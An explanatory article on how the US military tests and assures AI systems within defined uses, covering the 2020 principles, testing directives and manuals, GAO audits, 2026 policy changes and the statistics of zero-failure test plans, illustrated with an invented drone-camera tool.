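# Testing and assurance of military AI within defined uses, from design to service

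## What it means to test a military AI system within a defined use

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find objects in imagery, steer vehicles, schedule maintenance and summarise reports. Such a system has to be tested before a unit relies on it, but a test only shows how the system behaved under the conditions of that test. Testers therefore tie their results to a defined use, meaning the stated task, conditions, users and limits for which they tested the system and an official approved it. For example, a system that scores well over farmland on clear summer days may or may not do so over a town in the snow.

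Testing AI within defined uses has been official policy in the United States since February 2020, when the Department of Defense adopted a set of principles for its AI. (The Department has also used the name Department of War since 2025.) The policy affects a lot of software. The Department had reported 378 AI use cases by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

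### The "reliable" principle

The text originated with the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers then chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The Department asked the Board for ethical principles on AI in July 2018. In October 2019 the Board recommended five: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted them in February 2020, with changes to the wording, for both combat and non-combat functions.

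*DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, the Department of Defense's official announcement, covers defined uses under the principle "reliable". The Department's AI capabilities "will have explicit, well-defined uses", and their safety, security, and effectiveness will be "subject to testing and assurance within those defined uses across their entire life ...".

"Explicit" means that somebody has written down the use, preferably before the test, so that nobody can change it to fit the results. "Well-defined" means that two people who read the text and look at the same mission should agree on whether the mission falls within that use. "Safety, security, and effectiveness" are the qualities to examine. "Subject to" is the weakest phrase in the sentence, since a capability can be subject to testing without any rule on how much testing is enough, what counts as a pass or who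 decides. "Within those defined uses" means that a good result supports conclusions only about those uses. The life-cycle runs from requirements and design through testing, fielding and updates to retirement, so the duty continues after a unit receives the system.

### A drone-camera tool

In an invented example, a drone sends video to an analyst on the ground, and software flags armoured vehicles in the picture. The Department has had a real system of this general kind, Maven, since 2017. According to GAO, Maven detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity. A full statement of the invented tool's defined use could look like this.

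| Element | Defined use |
|---|---|
| Task | Draw a box around each tank, infantry fighting vehicle, armoured personnel carrier or self-propelled gun in view |
| Terrain | Open farmland, grassland and roads in a temperate climate, with scattered trees; no towns, closed forest, desert or snow cover |
| Weather and light | Daylight, no rain or fog, visibility of at least 5 km, no cloud between drone and ground |
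| Altitude and camera | 1,000 to 3,000 metres above the ground; one named colour camera, pointing at least 45 degrees below the horizon |
| Opponent | Vehicles in ordinary camouflage paint, at least half visible; no decoys, no patterns made to fool the software |
| User | An imagery analyst who has completed the course on the tool and watches one video feed at a time |
| What the output may be used for | Drawing the analyst's eye to part of the picture. The analyst identifies the vehicle. A box alone may not cue a weapon or add to a target list, and an absence of boxes is no evidence that an area is empty |
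| Configuration | One exact version of the trained model, with its alert threshold, display software and computer |

The tool may well draw a correct box around a tank in a snowy street at dusk, but nobody has shown that it will. The row on output matters as much as the row on weather, because the same model, if it misses some vehicles, can be useful for drawing an analyst's attention but unfit for declaring a road clear. The row on the opponent is the least reliable, because the opponent can take the tool outside its defined use at any time by putting out decoys.

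### From "domain of use" to "uses"

The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* (2019) says that AI systems should have an "explicit, well-defined domain of use" and that developers should test and assure their "safety, security, and robustness" within that domain.

A domain includes the conditions in which a system performs its task. The Board wanted developers to state their assumptions about the operating environment, the sensors, the data and the algorithm, which in the drone example fill the rows from terrain to opponent. Engineers call such a list of operating conditions an operational design domain. The adopted word, "uses", allows a much less detailed description. A programme could define the use as "flag armoured vehicles in drone video", test the tool over Californian desert, field it in a Baltic winter, and truthfully report that it had tested the tool within its defined use.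 Official labels already tend to omit operating conditions. GAO defines a use case as a specific scenario in which somebody employs AI, and the use cases it examined include "automatic target recognition" and "agentic AI". The first label names a task without conditions, and the second names neither. Programmes may hold fuller descriptions, but a tester could not plan a flight from either label alone. The plural "uses" also allows one system to have any number of them.

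Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances. Effectiveness concerns whether users can do their job with the system, and a tool that works very well nine days in ten but fails in thin haze may still count as effective on average. Dropping the word "robustness" probably matters less in practice than the wording suggests. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), part of a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes operational testers measuring effectiveness in conditions as close as possible to combat, which also tests some robustness. Emelia Probasco still argued for restoring the word in a 2022 paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, because AI systems are brittle and an enemy will look for the places where they break.

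The looser reading may not have been intended. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, attributed most of the changes to lawyers and said the final text kept "the spirit and intent" of the draft, according to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020). The edits tightened some parts of the draft and loosened others. The Department widened "traceable" from technical experts to all relevant personnel, but cut from "governable" an explicit mention of human or automated shutdown. A programme office, though, has only the final text to work from.

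The text has modest legal force. The Department of Defense (2021) reaffirmed the principles in a memorandum that applies them to AI "of any scale", including business software, and calls for a test framework with real-time monitoring. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, said of the memorandum, "it's not a department instruction". Directives and manuals contain firmer requirements.

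In January 2026, the Department of War (2026) issued a strategy that lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding and calls for putting the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of public release. It also creates a board that can waive non-statutory requirements, which include principles that rest on a memorandum. The strategy does not repeal the principles, and in October 2026 GAO still described the Department's approach to AI as implementing them. The strategy also requires "any lawful use" language in AI contracts. That language governs which uses a vendor may forbid, so it can be compatible with defined uses. A contract may allow every lawful use while the Department approves only the ones it has tested. It is unclear whether the Department will keep what a contract allows separate from what it approves.

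### Four qualities that come apart

Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm to people, equipment and surroundings. Security is resistance to an opponent who tries to steal, alter or fool the system. Effectiveness is how well typical users accomplish the mission with the system. Reliability, in the standard engineering sense, is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions.

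The drone tool could have almost any combination of these properties. If it finds nearly every vehicle until someone works out a paint pattern that hides tanks from it, it is effective but insecure. A tamper-proof version that finds only four in ten vehicles, month after month, is secure and consistent but of little use. A third version that finds vehicles very well is effective but unsafe if it leaves the last frame and its detection boxes on the screen when the video link drops, so that the analyst reports tanks where a column of refugees now stands.

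The Department's reliability principle leaves out reliability itself, in the sense of consistent performance over time. Probasco gives the example of software that correctly recognises mobile missile carriers 99.99 percent of the time when new but 98 percent of the time later on, mistaking the rest for civilian vehicles such as buses. In 10,000 sightings, that decline would raise the number of mistakes from one to 200. Probasco criticises the Department for folding separate qualities into one word and losing the idea of consistency over time. The criticism about consistency seems a little harsh, since testing systems "across their entire life-cycles" ought to expose such a decline. But the principle does not require the Department to set a minimum level of performance, and engineers do have to measure each quality separately, with different methods and often different specialists.

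### Testing, evaluation and assurance

Testing produces data on how a system behaves under stated conditions. Evaluation is the judgement of those data against criteria. The two are usually paired as "test and evaluation", but either can fail without the other. Even a careful test cannot show whether a system is good enough if nobody has said what result would be good enough.

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it serves its intended purpose. For the drone tool, verification might establish that the boxes appear within half a second and that the software finds the required share of vehicles in a fixed set of labelled video. Validation would establish whether analysts find more vehicles, and find them sooner, with the tool than without it. The tool could pass verification but fail validation, for instance by drawing so many false boxes that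 analysts stop looking at them.

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in its defined use. The evidence includes test results, design reviews, records of the training data and experience in service. An assurance case sets out in writing the claims, the evidence and the argument connecting them. The assurance required depends on the stakes. The Defense Innovation Board thought that a system which puts no life, well-being or property at risk might need little or none.

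American practice divides testing into two kinds. In developmental testing, engineers check a system against its specification while they build it. In operational testing, typical users try to do the mission with it in realistic conditions. Developmental testing of the drone tool might use recorded video and then flights over vehicles parked on a range. Operational testing might have analysts from an ordinary unit watch live video during an exercise while an opposing force moves and hides.

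According to the National Academies committee, the Air Force traditionally runs developmental and operational test as separate phases for aircraft. A system that fails developmental test goes back to the designers, and one that fails operational test goes back to developmental test. A system that passes operational test is fielded. It reaches "initial operating capability" when an ordinary unit can use it effectively and, often years later, "full operational capability" when it can do everything intended. At that point development and testing are complete.

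The committee saw no such end point for AI. A model in service needs monitoring because conditions change. When performance slips, the unit has to record the sensor data, send it back, have the model retrained and have testers check the new version under both old and new conditions. Development and use overlap, and the committee found no clear line between developmental and operational testing for AI. It wrote that the Air Force's established processes "fail" when applied to AI. That verdict dates from 2023 and rests largely on briefings and a handful of programmes such as Maven, but the description of the cycle is hard to dispute.

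### Why learned systems are different

With conventional weapons software, engineers write requirements, programmers write code to meet them, and a tester can trace a wrong output to a line of code and from there to a requirement. For a model that detects tanks in images, nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a tank looks like, so developers collect labelled images instead. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the model until the boxes it draws around tanks match the labels. The images serve as an incomplete specification, since no collection contains every tank in every setting.

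A model's behaviour depends on its training data. If most of the tanks in the training images wear woodland camouflage, the model may learn the camouflage along with the tank, and do worse in a region where armies paint vehicles differently. A mismatch between training or test data and the data in use is called distribution shift. The National Academies committee said that models in service are certain to encounter conditions absent from their training data and behave in ways nobody anticipated. Defining the use narrows the range of surprises but does not let testers list them in advance.

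Updates are the other difficulty. Retraining can change the numbers throughout a model, so a version that has learned to detect tanks in stubble fields may have become worse at detecting them on roads. Testers check for this with regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after a change. Testing is easier if the model is "frozen", the Board's word for one that stops learning before it enters service, because the model in the field is then the same one that testers examined. A model that keeps learning in service is designed to change, so its performance moves away from its test results. The Department's operational test office recommended a new operational test before fielding any substantive update to a system whose failure could endanger lives or a mission, and the committee agreed.

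Ordinary software has some of these problems too. Large programs have gaps in their specifications and get frequent patches, but a programmer can usually say which functions a patch affects. The Defense Innovation Board also named two limits that more testing may not remove. A predictive model may have no correct answer to check against at the time, and AI systems that feed one another may have too many possible interactions to test adequately.

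### Single-task models, general-purpose models and agents

The drone tool contains a single-task model. It takes in a video frame and outputs boxes, and a user cannot get it to produce anything else.

A general-purpose model, such as a large language model that also accepts images, can do many tasks it wasn't specifically built for. An analyst could ask it to find the vehicles in the same frame, then ask which one to strike first, then paste in an intercepted message for translation. The table above would still validly define an approved use, but the model's design would no longer restrict users to the first row. Instructions, surrounding software and supervision would have to do that, and each needs its own evidence. In an opinion piece for The Cipher Brief, *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses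 imagery for the US military, argued for accrediting models use by use rather than giving them blanket approval. Under that scheme, a general model might coordinate the workflow while separately accredited, narrow functions carry out the tasks. This is close to what the 2020 principle implies for such models.

An AI agent is a model with tools, memory and a control loop that pursues a goal over many steps. An agent told to find an armoured battalion might steer a drone, search last week's imagery, classify two sightings as the same column and draft a report. Each step depends on the one before, so a tester has to examine sequences of actions as well as single images. The defined use also has to include the tools and data the agent can access.

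The Department of War strategy backs both kinds. One of its projects develops agents for battle management, up to and including "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Another, GenAI.mil, gives three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models. Because GenAI.mil has no single task, somebody would have to write a table like the drone tool's for each job its users give it.

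## Written test requirements, and audits of whether programmes meet them

The 2020 principle gives no figure for how much testing is enough. More detail appears in the Department's directives, instructions and manuals, which are binding, and in its guidebooks, which are advisory. These documents are fairly specific about the kinds of evidence a programme has to produce, but they seldom state how well a system has to perform, and they mostly leave each programme to decide which changes require a new test. Much of what the public knows about whether programmes produce the evidence comes from GAO.

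### The directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the oldest of these rules and has the narrowest scope. The Department first issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The 2023 edition calls for rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, and for realistic developmental and operational tests. To be realistic, the tests have to show that the weapon behaves as expected against an enemy who adapts to it and tries practical countermeasures. Senior officials also have to approve some autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding.

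Once a weapon has been through initial operational testing, the directive requires new checks after any further change to confirm that its critical safety features still work. These start with a regression test of the software. A new software build for a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target, then dives on it) would require these checks even if the change looked trivial.

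The invented drone-camera tool probably falls outside the directive, because its defined use forbids cueing a weapon. If a unit connected the same boxes to a launcher, the directive would probably apply, even though the model had not changed. The written use therefore affects which rules a system has to meet and which tests it has to pass.

### The operational testing manual

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024, applies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems that the Department acquires, whether or not they are weapons. It comes from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who judges new systems independently of the programmes that build them.

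Its most useful requirement covers the data used to train and test a model. Developers train the model on a training set and tune it on a validation set. They share a test set with the testers so that both measure the finished model in the same way. The testers also keep an independent test set to themselves, which must share no items with the other sets, include examples unlike the training data, and allow for faulty inputs. A developer who has the test images can unintentionally fit a model to them, and a high score is then weak evidence of how the model will perform on new images. Withholding the images rules out this explanation for a good result.

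The table below applies the manual's main requirements to the drone tool. The right-hand column is invented.

| Stage | Evidence the manual asks for | What it might mean for the drone tool |
|---|---|---|
| Test planning | A data card and a model card (short documents on the data's origin and the model's limits), performance metrics, a monitoring plan | The cards record that the training images show temperate farmland in daylight |
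| Model test | Scores on the independent test set | Video from new flights, plus frames with haze, a dirty lens or a broken link |
| Whole-system test | Results with the planned hardware and typical users, including whether users can tell when the system leaves its expected limits | Testers record whether analysts notice that the drone has drifted over a town |
| Survivability test | Attempts to poison the data, evade the model or extract information from it | An opposing team tries paint patterns and decoys |
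| Service | Timely detection of drift, criteria that trigger a new test, a way back to an earlier version | A new camera triggers a retest |

The metrics it names include precision and recall. Recall is the share of real vehicles that the tool finds, and precision is the share of the boxes it draws that contain a real vehicle. If 100 vehicles pass under the drone and the tool draws 120 boxes, 90 of them correct, recall is 90 percent and precision is 75 percent. A programme can usually raise one by changing the alert threshold, but that lowers the other, so a defined use needs a minimum for both.

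Testers also have to define "adequacy criteria", which are standards for the test itself. The manual's first example measures how far the test data differ from the training data, because a test on near-copies of the training images is too easy. Its second checks whether the test data contain the combinations of features that occur in operations. A test set for the drone tool might include many images with thin haze at noon and many with low sun in clear air, but none with both haze and low sun, when an analyst may most need help.

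The manual doesn't set a minimum score or a minimum number of tests. Developers repeat training until the model reaches "the required performance metrics", which come from the programme's own requirements. This is defensible, since no single figure could suit both a maintenance scheduler and a missile, but a programme with vague requirements can follow the manual and still have no standard that its model could fail. The programme manager also has to write down what triggers a retest, but the manual doesn't specify what those triggers should be.

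The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the drone tool does. Its larger omission is generative AI, including large language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which sequence of actions earns a reward. The operational test office intended to add both when test procedures matured. The manual still tells planners to allow for hallucinations, a failure typical of generative models.

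### Developmental testing without comprehensive tests

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives government test teams non-binding advice on testing systems during development. Its executive summary describes traditional comprehensive testing as "no longer feasible for many AI components".

The guidebook gives several reasons. Models can be unpredictable in practice and sensitive to small changes in input. They depend on their training data in complicated ways, and developers change them quickly. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of internal parameters, most of which have no plain interpretation. One high-definition colour frame from a drone consists of about 6.2 million numbers, and testers could try only a tiny fraction of the frames that a single summer over farmland might produce.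 Nobody tests large conventional programs exhaustively either, but a programmer can often argue from the code that two inputs will be treated the same way, and test only one of them. That argument is much harder to make for a learned model.

According to the guidebook, these factors make it difficult to generalise from particular tests. This problem affects the whole policy of defined uses. An official who approves the drone tool for farmland in daylight is generalising from the farmland that testers flew over to all other farmland. A narrow definition reduces how far the official must generalise, but does not remove the need to do so.

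As partial remedies, the guidebook recommends that testers join a project early, while the model is still changing, and help write testable requirements, such as a minimum recall for half-visible vehicles at 3,000 metres instead of "reliable detection". Testers should also feed results into the concept of employment, the plan for how a unit will use the system. If the drone tool does badly above 2,000 metres, lowering the altitude limit may be quicker than retraining the model.

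The guidebook also recommends formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for showing that a component satisfies a stated property. For the drone tool, an engineer might prove that the display always clears its boxes when the video link drops. Nobody could prove in the same way that the model finds tanks, because there is no exact specification of what a tank looks like. Formal methods are therefore likely to help most with the conventional software around a model.

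Like the manual, the guidebook's first edition leaves the testing of generative AI to later.

### Allied and international texts

America's allies have adopted similar wording. NATO's principles of responsible use, part of its 2021 AI strategy, call for explicit, well-defined use cases and for testing and assurance within them throughout the life cycle. NATO kept "robustness", which the Department had replaced with "effectiveness" a year earlier. The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text that the United States promoted, uses the American wording on safety, security and effectiveness. It adds that states should check that systems still learning in service haven't lost critical safety features.

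Neither text gives testers day-to-day instructions. Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, comes closer. It turns the ministry's ethical principles for AI into duties for project teams throughout a system's life, and it applies to defence AI generally, whereas Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons.

### What changed in 2026

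The Department's January 2026 strategy sets a 30-day target for new commercial models and provides for a board that can waive non-statutory requirements. The board cannot waive the operational and live-fire testing that Congress has written into law. Much of the detail on AI, such as the withheld test set, probably rests on Department policy alone, so the board could waive it. There may be little to waive for the models to be adopted fastest under the strategy, because they are generative models, which the manual excludes and the guidebook defers. According to GAO, the strategy does direct the Department to use metrics that assess how new AI capabilities affect the mission. In principle this requires validation, but metrics gathered after fielding cannot replace testing before it.

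In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. Assurance is one of its four "pillars", along with adoption, adaptation and accountability. The memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and requires the measures for assuring them to include testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

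Its definitions differ from the 2020 principle in ways that matter for test planning. Robustness includes maintaining a level of performance "outside intended operating conditions", so a test confined to the defined use can't fully demonstrate it. For the drone tool, testers would need at least some flights over towns and snow to learn whether performance declines gradually or collapses. The definition of reliability omits the usual engineering phrase "for a given time", which is unfortunate given Probasco's complaint about consistency.

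One clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Vendors often change commercial models on their own schedule, and earlier test results may not apply to the new version. The clause gives the government a chance to retest before it accepts the change, but doesn't require a retest.

The memorandum also gave the Secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, which the Department must then review every year. The Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating national security AI. A roadmap on computing is to include an AI test range, if Congress funds it. Outsiders may not see all the results, because the memorandum allows for classified test methods and for publication only "where appropriate".

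The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the memorandum as treating speed and safeguards as joint requirements. The memorandum does so at least formally. It gave officials the same 120 days to speed up the purchase of new models and to produce the standard test methods, although the second task is a good deal harder.

A September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone systems waives repeat safety reviews for the same system, configuration and use case unless a material change creates new risk. This is a sensible application of defined uses, because the old evidence still holds if nothing relevant has changed. Much depends on how fully the use case is described. If it is only "protect a base from small drones", it covers both a desert airfield and a port surrounded by apartment blocks, though falling debris is much more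 dangerous at the port. Somebody must also decide which changes are material, a judgement that Directive 3000.09 avoided by requiring new checks after any change.

### A notional programme in the software pathway

A programme office usually works from several documents. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether those documents together tell an office what to do. They studied the software acquisition pathway, the Department's main route for buying software, which favours small, frequent releases over one large delivery.

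The analysis took two invented programmes through the pathway's planning phase. "Targeting AI" combines imagery, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator, and runs on computers near the front with poor communications. The other, a conventional flight planner, works out fuel-efficient routes from weather, airspace and aircraft data. Because both programmes follow the same pathway, a problem that appears only with Targeting AI probably comes from its being AI. The analysis then covered five concerns, rating guidance "explicit" if it contained a direct mandate, role, trigger or content requirement, "partial" if it was relevant but too general to apply consistently, and "absent" if there was nothing meaningful.

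| Concern | Rating for Targeting AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance and rights | Partial | Required content on the origin, labelling quality and versions of training data |
| Assurance and testing | Explicit, with supplementary guidance | AI-specific acceptance criteria in the core documents |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, model and software versions |
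| Life-cycle management | Partial | Standard triggers for detecting drift, retraining and renewed approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | A required planning document or review point |

The pathway's core instructions are explicit about testing in that they require a test strategy, automated testing and reusable test scripts. These requirements are adequate for the flight planner, which should produce the same route from the same inputs, so a tester can compare the result with a known answer. Targeting AI needs different acceptance criteria, such as a minimum rate of correct recommendations in each set of conditions and a limit on how far that rate may fall when conditions change. Lugo and Davis found the core documents less specific on these points. The detail is in supplementary guidance from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads AI policy for the Department.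 A programme office that doesn't know about this guidance could write a test strategy suited to a flight planner and believe it had complied.

The missing record of versions also affects testing. If a fielded model recommends a wrong target, investigators need to know which data, model weights and software produced the recommendation. Without that record, they may be unable to tell a coding error from poisoned data, or to return to a version that testers had approved.

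One researcher, the only one of the two with direct experience of defence acquisition, did all the coding for these ratings, so the study reports no measure of agreement between coders. The study also stops at the planning phase and examines no real programme. Its list of principal documents omits Manual 5000.101, which applies to every acquisition pathway and would cover a supervised model like the one in Targeting AI. The manual requires a monitoring plan and written retest triggers, so including it would strengthen the guidance on life-cycle management. The rating would probably remain "partial", however, because the manual leaves the content of the triggers to the programme.

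The omission tends to support Lugo and Davis's main finding that relevant guidance usually exists but doesn't reliably reach the documents a programme office has to produce. They recommend an AI branch of the software pathway, with required content for each planning document.

### Programmes that began without requirements

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) shows the effects of late requirements on real purchases. Auditors reviewed 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies, along with 44 contracts and agreements from 2018 to 2025. Four of the acquisitions were military: Maven, an Air Force chatbot called NIPRGPT, the Army's Project Linchpin for AI infrastructure and testing, and Cyclops, which is meant to improve targeting for a new infantry fighting vehicle. GAO chose the cases for variety and says the findings cannot be generalized. The evidence is stronger because auditors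 read the contracts as well as talking to officials.

Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told GAO that the Department first funded Maven without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted the capability quickly. They later found that they could not hold vendors to account for weekly deliverables. By the time of the audit, Maven had become the Department's best-known AI system, and the officials were adding metrics and performance requirements before awarding follow-on contracts. Starting quickly produced a system that units use, but it left the government for a time without an agreed standard for testing it.

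Vendors sometimes supply AI that the buyer did not ask for. The General Services Administration, which buys for the civilian government, acquired maintenance software that came with a chatbot as an extra. The agency had set no requirements for a chatbot, so it had nothing to test it against. In another civilian case, emergency managers used an existing contract to save time and then found that its terms did not let them require testing after the award.

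Officials from all five agencies that GAO interviewed, including the Department of Commerce, described early testing and continuous evaluation as a challenge. GAO had picked out challenges that most of the agencies raised and then checked them with all five, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than if each had raised the problem independently. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology said that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist because AI services vary so much.

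GAO's main finding was that none of the four agencies systematically recorded what it had learned. The clearest example, again a civilian one, involves emergency managers who used a model to assess storm damage from aerial images. They noticed that it struggled to tell types of dwelling apart, and they expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. Both points would have been a good start on a defined use for the model. The managers told the vendor but wrote neither point down, so a colleague in another state had no way to learn of them. The Department of Defense agreed to require its officials to collect such lessons.

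### A survey of ten projects

GAO examined the Department's own principles more directly in its October 2026 review. Auditors surveyed ten parts of the Department about one selected AI use case each, and a majority reported at least initial steps towards applying the responsible AI tenets, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026). The tenets come from the 2021 memorandum that reaffirmed the 2020 principles. The use cases included tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions.

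Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, KJZZ reported. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after it was fielded. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use.

The survey shows that such gaps exist in some projects, but not how common they are. It covered fewer than 3 percent of the Department's reported use cases, and GAO chose which ones to include. Even in a random sample of ten, a result of three out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 7 and 65 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

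The answers are also an official's account of a project, and they contain no test results. An official may not know about a monitoring plan that a contractor has written, or may report alignment because a template mentions the tenets. GAO's Alissa Czyz pointed out that some projects were at an early stage. For those projects, "don't know" may mean the work had not been done yet. But the manual places the monitoring plan in the test strategy, so a supervised system should not go long without one. The answer about risks could even be a good sign, because a team that has found no risks in operational use may not have looked for them carefully.

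Press accounts differ on the answer about requirements. According to the review, as quoted by KJZZ, requirements were not "aligned with Responsible AI tenets". EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) makes a stronger claim, reporting that the four respondents said no requirements matched the tenets. In either version, the requirements could still be testable, because a programme could specify recall, weather and altitude in detail without mentioning responsible AI. The reported answers do not show how many of the ten projects had a written description of their use as detailed as the drone tool's.

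The findings about staff are better supported because they come from counts. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to build trust in AI through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks the Department set itself in 2022 to put its principles into practice were still incomplete in April 2026. The working council that brings the Department's components together on the subject did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials said other work had taken priority, including guidance on generative AI, which the testing manual and the guidebook both lack. Four components told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that more collaboration could have eased.

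The Department accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. But CDAO officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while their office was being reorganised under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

### Cuts to the operational test office

The operational test office has shrunk as well. In May 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered a cut in its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and an end to contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), an account of a GAO report from June 2026. By September 2025 the office had recovered to 45 posts. Over one year the number of programmes on its oversight list fell from 265 to 173, having stayed between 237 and 266 in the previous four years. Some of the programmes removed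 had finished testing, and the Department had cancelled or merged others. Even so, programmes per civilian post rose from about two to nearly four.

GAO looked in particular at the middle tier of acquisition, a fast track that skips some of the usual steps. As of February 2026, the office's list included 15 of roughly 110 active efforts on that track. The share is low partly because the law does not explicitly give the office authority over the fast track, although the office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to extend its oversight there. Staff who assess individual programmes warned GAO that the services could use fast tracks to avoid legally required tests. These figures cover weapons of every kind, and the account does not include a count of the efforts that involve AI.

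The reorganisation abolished the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which seems the natural place to write the missing chapters of Manual 5000.101 on generative AI and reinforcement learning. It is unclear who would write them now. The office did protect some capacity, and set up new units for cyber and space.

GAO concluded that the cuts to the test office make troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. It reported no confirmed case of a fielded weapon with a problem that the office had missed, but this is only weak evidence that the cuts are harmless, because a smaller office would also find fewer problems.

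Hegseth has defended the changes on grounds of cost and speed. The memorandum ordering the cuts projected savings of $300 million a year. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," Hegseth said in November 2025. The argument is that delay is also dangerous, because troops must fight with something worse, or with nothing, until a new system arrives. In January 2026 Hegseth applied this reasoning to AI, saying that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11 similarly refers to "surging demand" for AI.

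Some people who buy these systems also complain about delay, but their complaints are mostly about contracts, market research and approvals, and don't show that independent testing causes much of it. Officials on Project Linchpin told GAO that the traditional pattern of five years' development followed by maintenance does not suit AI. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs said that an ordinary contract could take two years to award. A model chosen at the start of that process would be badly out of date by the end.

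Hegseth's trade also works only if the new system is better than what it replaces in the conditions where troops will use it, which operational tests are meant to determine. Owen Daniels of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same thing as operationally effective AI. The Department took much the same view in 2022, when it presented responsible AI as a way to overcome users' hesitancy and so speed up adoption.

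Congress directed the test office to report on how the reorganisation had affected its testing within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act becoming law. As of May 2026, the office had not submitted the report, according to Defense News.

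## What a finite number of tests can prove

Under the Department's testing manual, each programme decides how well a system must perform and how many tests are needed to show it. Once a programme has chosen a minimum success rate, it can calculate the number of tests with elementary statistics. But the calculation holds only under conditions that military testers often can't arrange.

### The zero-failure rule

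In each trial of the invented drone-camera tool, the drone flies once past one armoured vehicle, and the tool succeeds if it draws a box around the vehicle. The tool's reliability, R, is the probability that it succeeds in a single trial. If R is the same in every trial and the trials are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. A tool with a reliability of 95 percent succeeds in ten trials in a row about 60 percent of the time, so ten successes are weak evidence that a tool is more than 95 percent reliable. The same tool succeeds in 59 in a row only 4.8 percent of the time.

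To plan a test, testers pick a confidence level C and require that a tool with a reliability of only R should pass with a probability of at most 1 − C:

Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(R), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the zero-failure rule:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

| Reliability to show | Failure-free trials needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
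| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

For 95 percent confidence, the number of trials a tool must complete without a failure is about three divided by the permitted failure rate, so cutting that rate to a tenth takes ten times as many trials. The confidence level means that a tool below the required standard would pass the test less than 5 percent of the time. It does not mean that a particular tool that passes has a 95 percent probability of meeting the standard.

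A single failure makes the test longer. If the plan permits one, an inadequate tool can pass in two ways, with no failures or with exactly one, and the condition becomes:

Rⁿ + nRⁿ⁻¹(1 − R) ≤ 1 − C

Showing 95 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence takes at least 59 trials if no failures are permitted, 93 if one is permitted and 124 if two are. Testers have to fix the permitted number beforehand. If they plan 59 trials but extend to 93 after seeing one failure, a tool with 95 percent reliability has about a 7.5 percent chance of passing at either 59 or 93 trials, which is more than the 5 percent that 95 percent confidence allows.

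The rule makes it unlikely that users will get a bad tool, but a good tool can still often fail the test. Training slides from 2012 by DOT&E, the Department's operational test office, list power alongside confidence and breadth of coverage as things statistics can determine. Power is the probability that an adequate system will pass. A tool with 99 percent reliability, well above the requirement, passes the 59-trial test only 55 percent of the time. It passes the 93-trial test, which permits one failure, 76 percent of the time.

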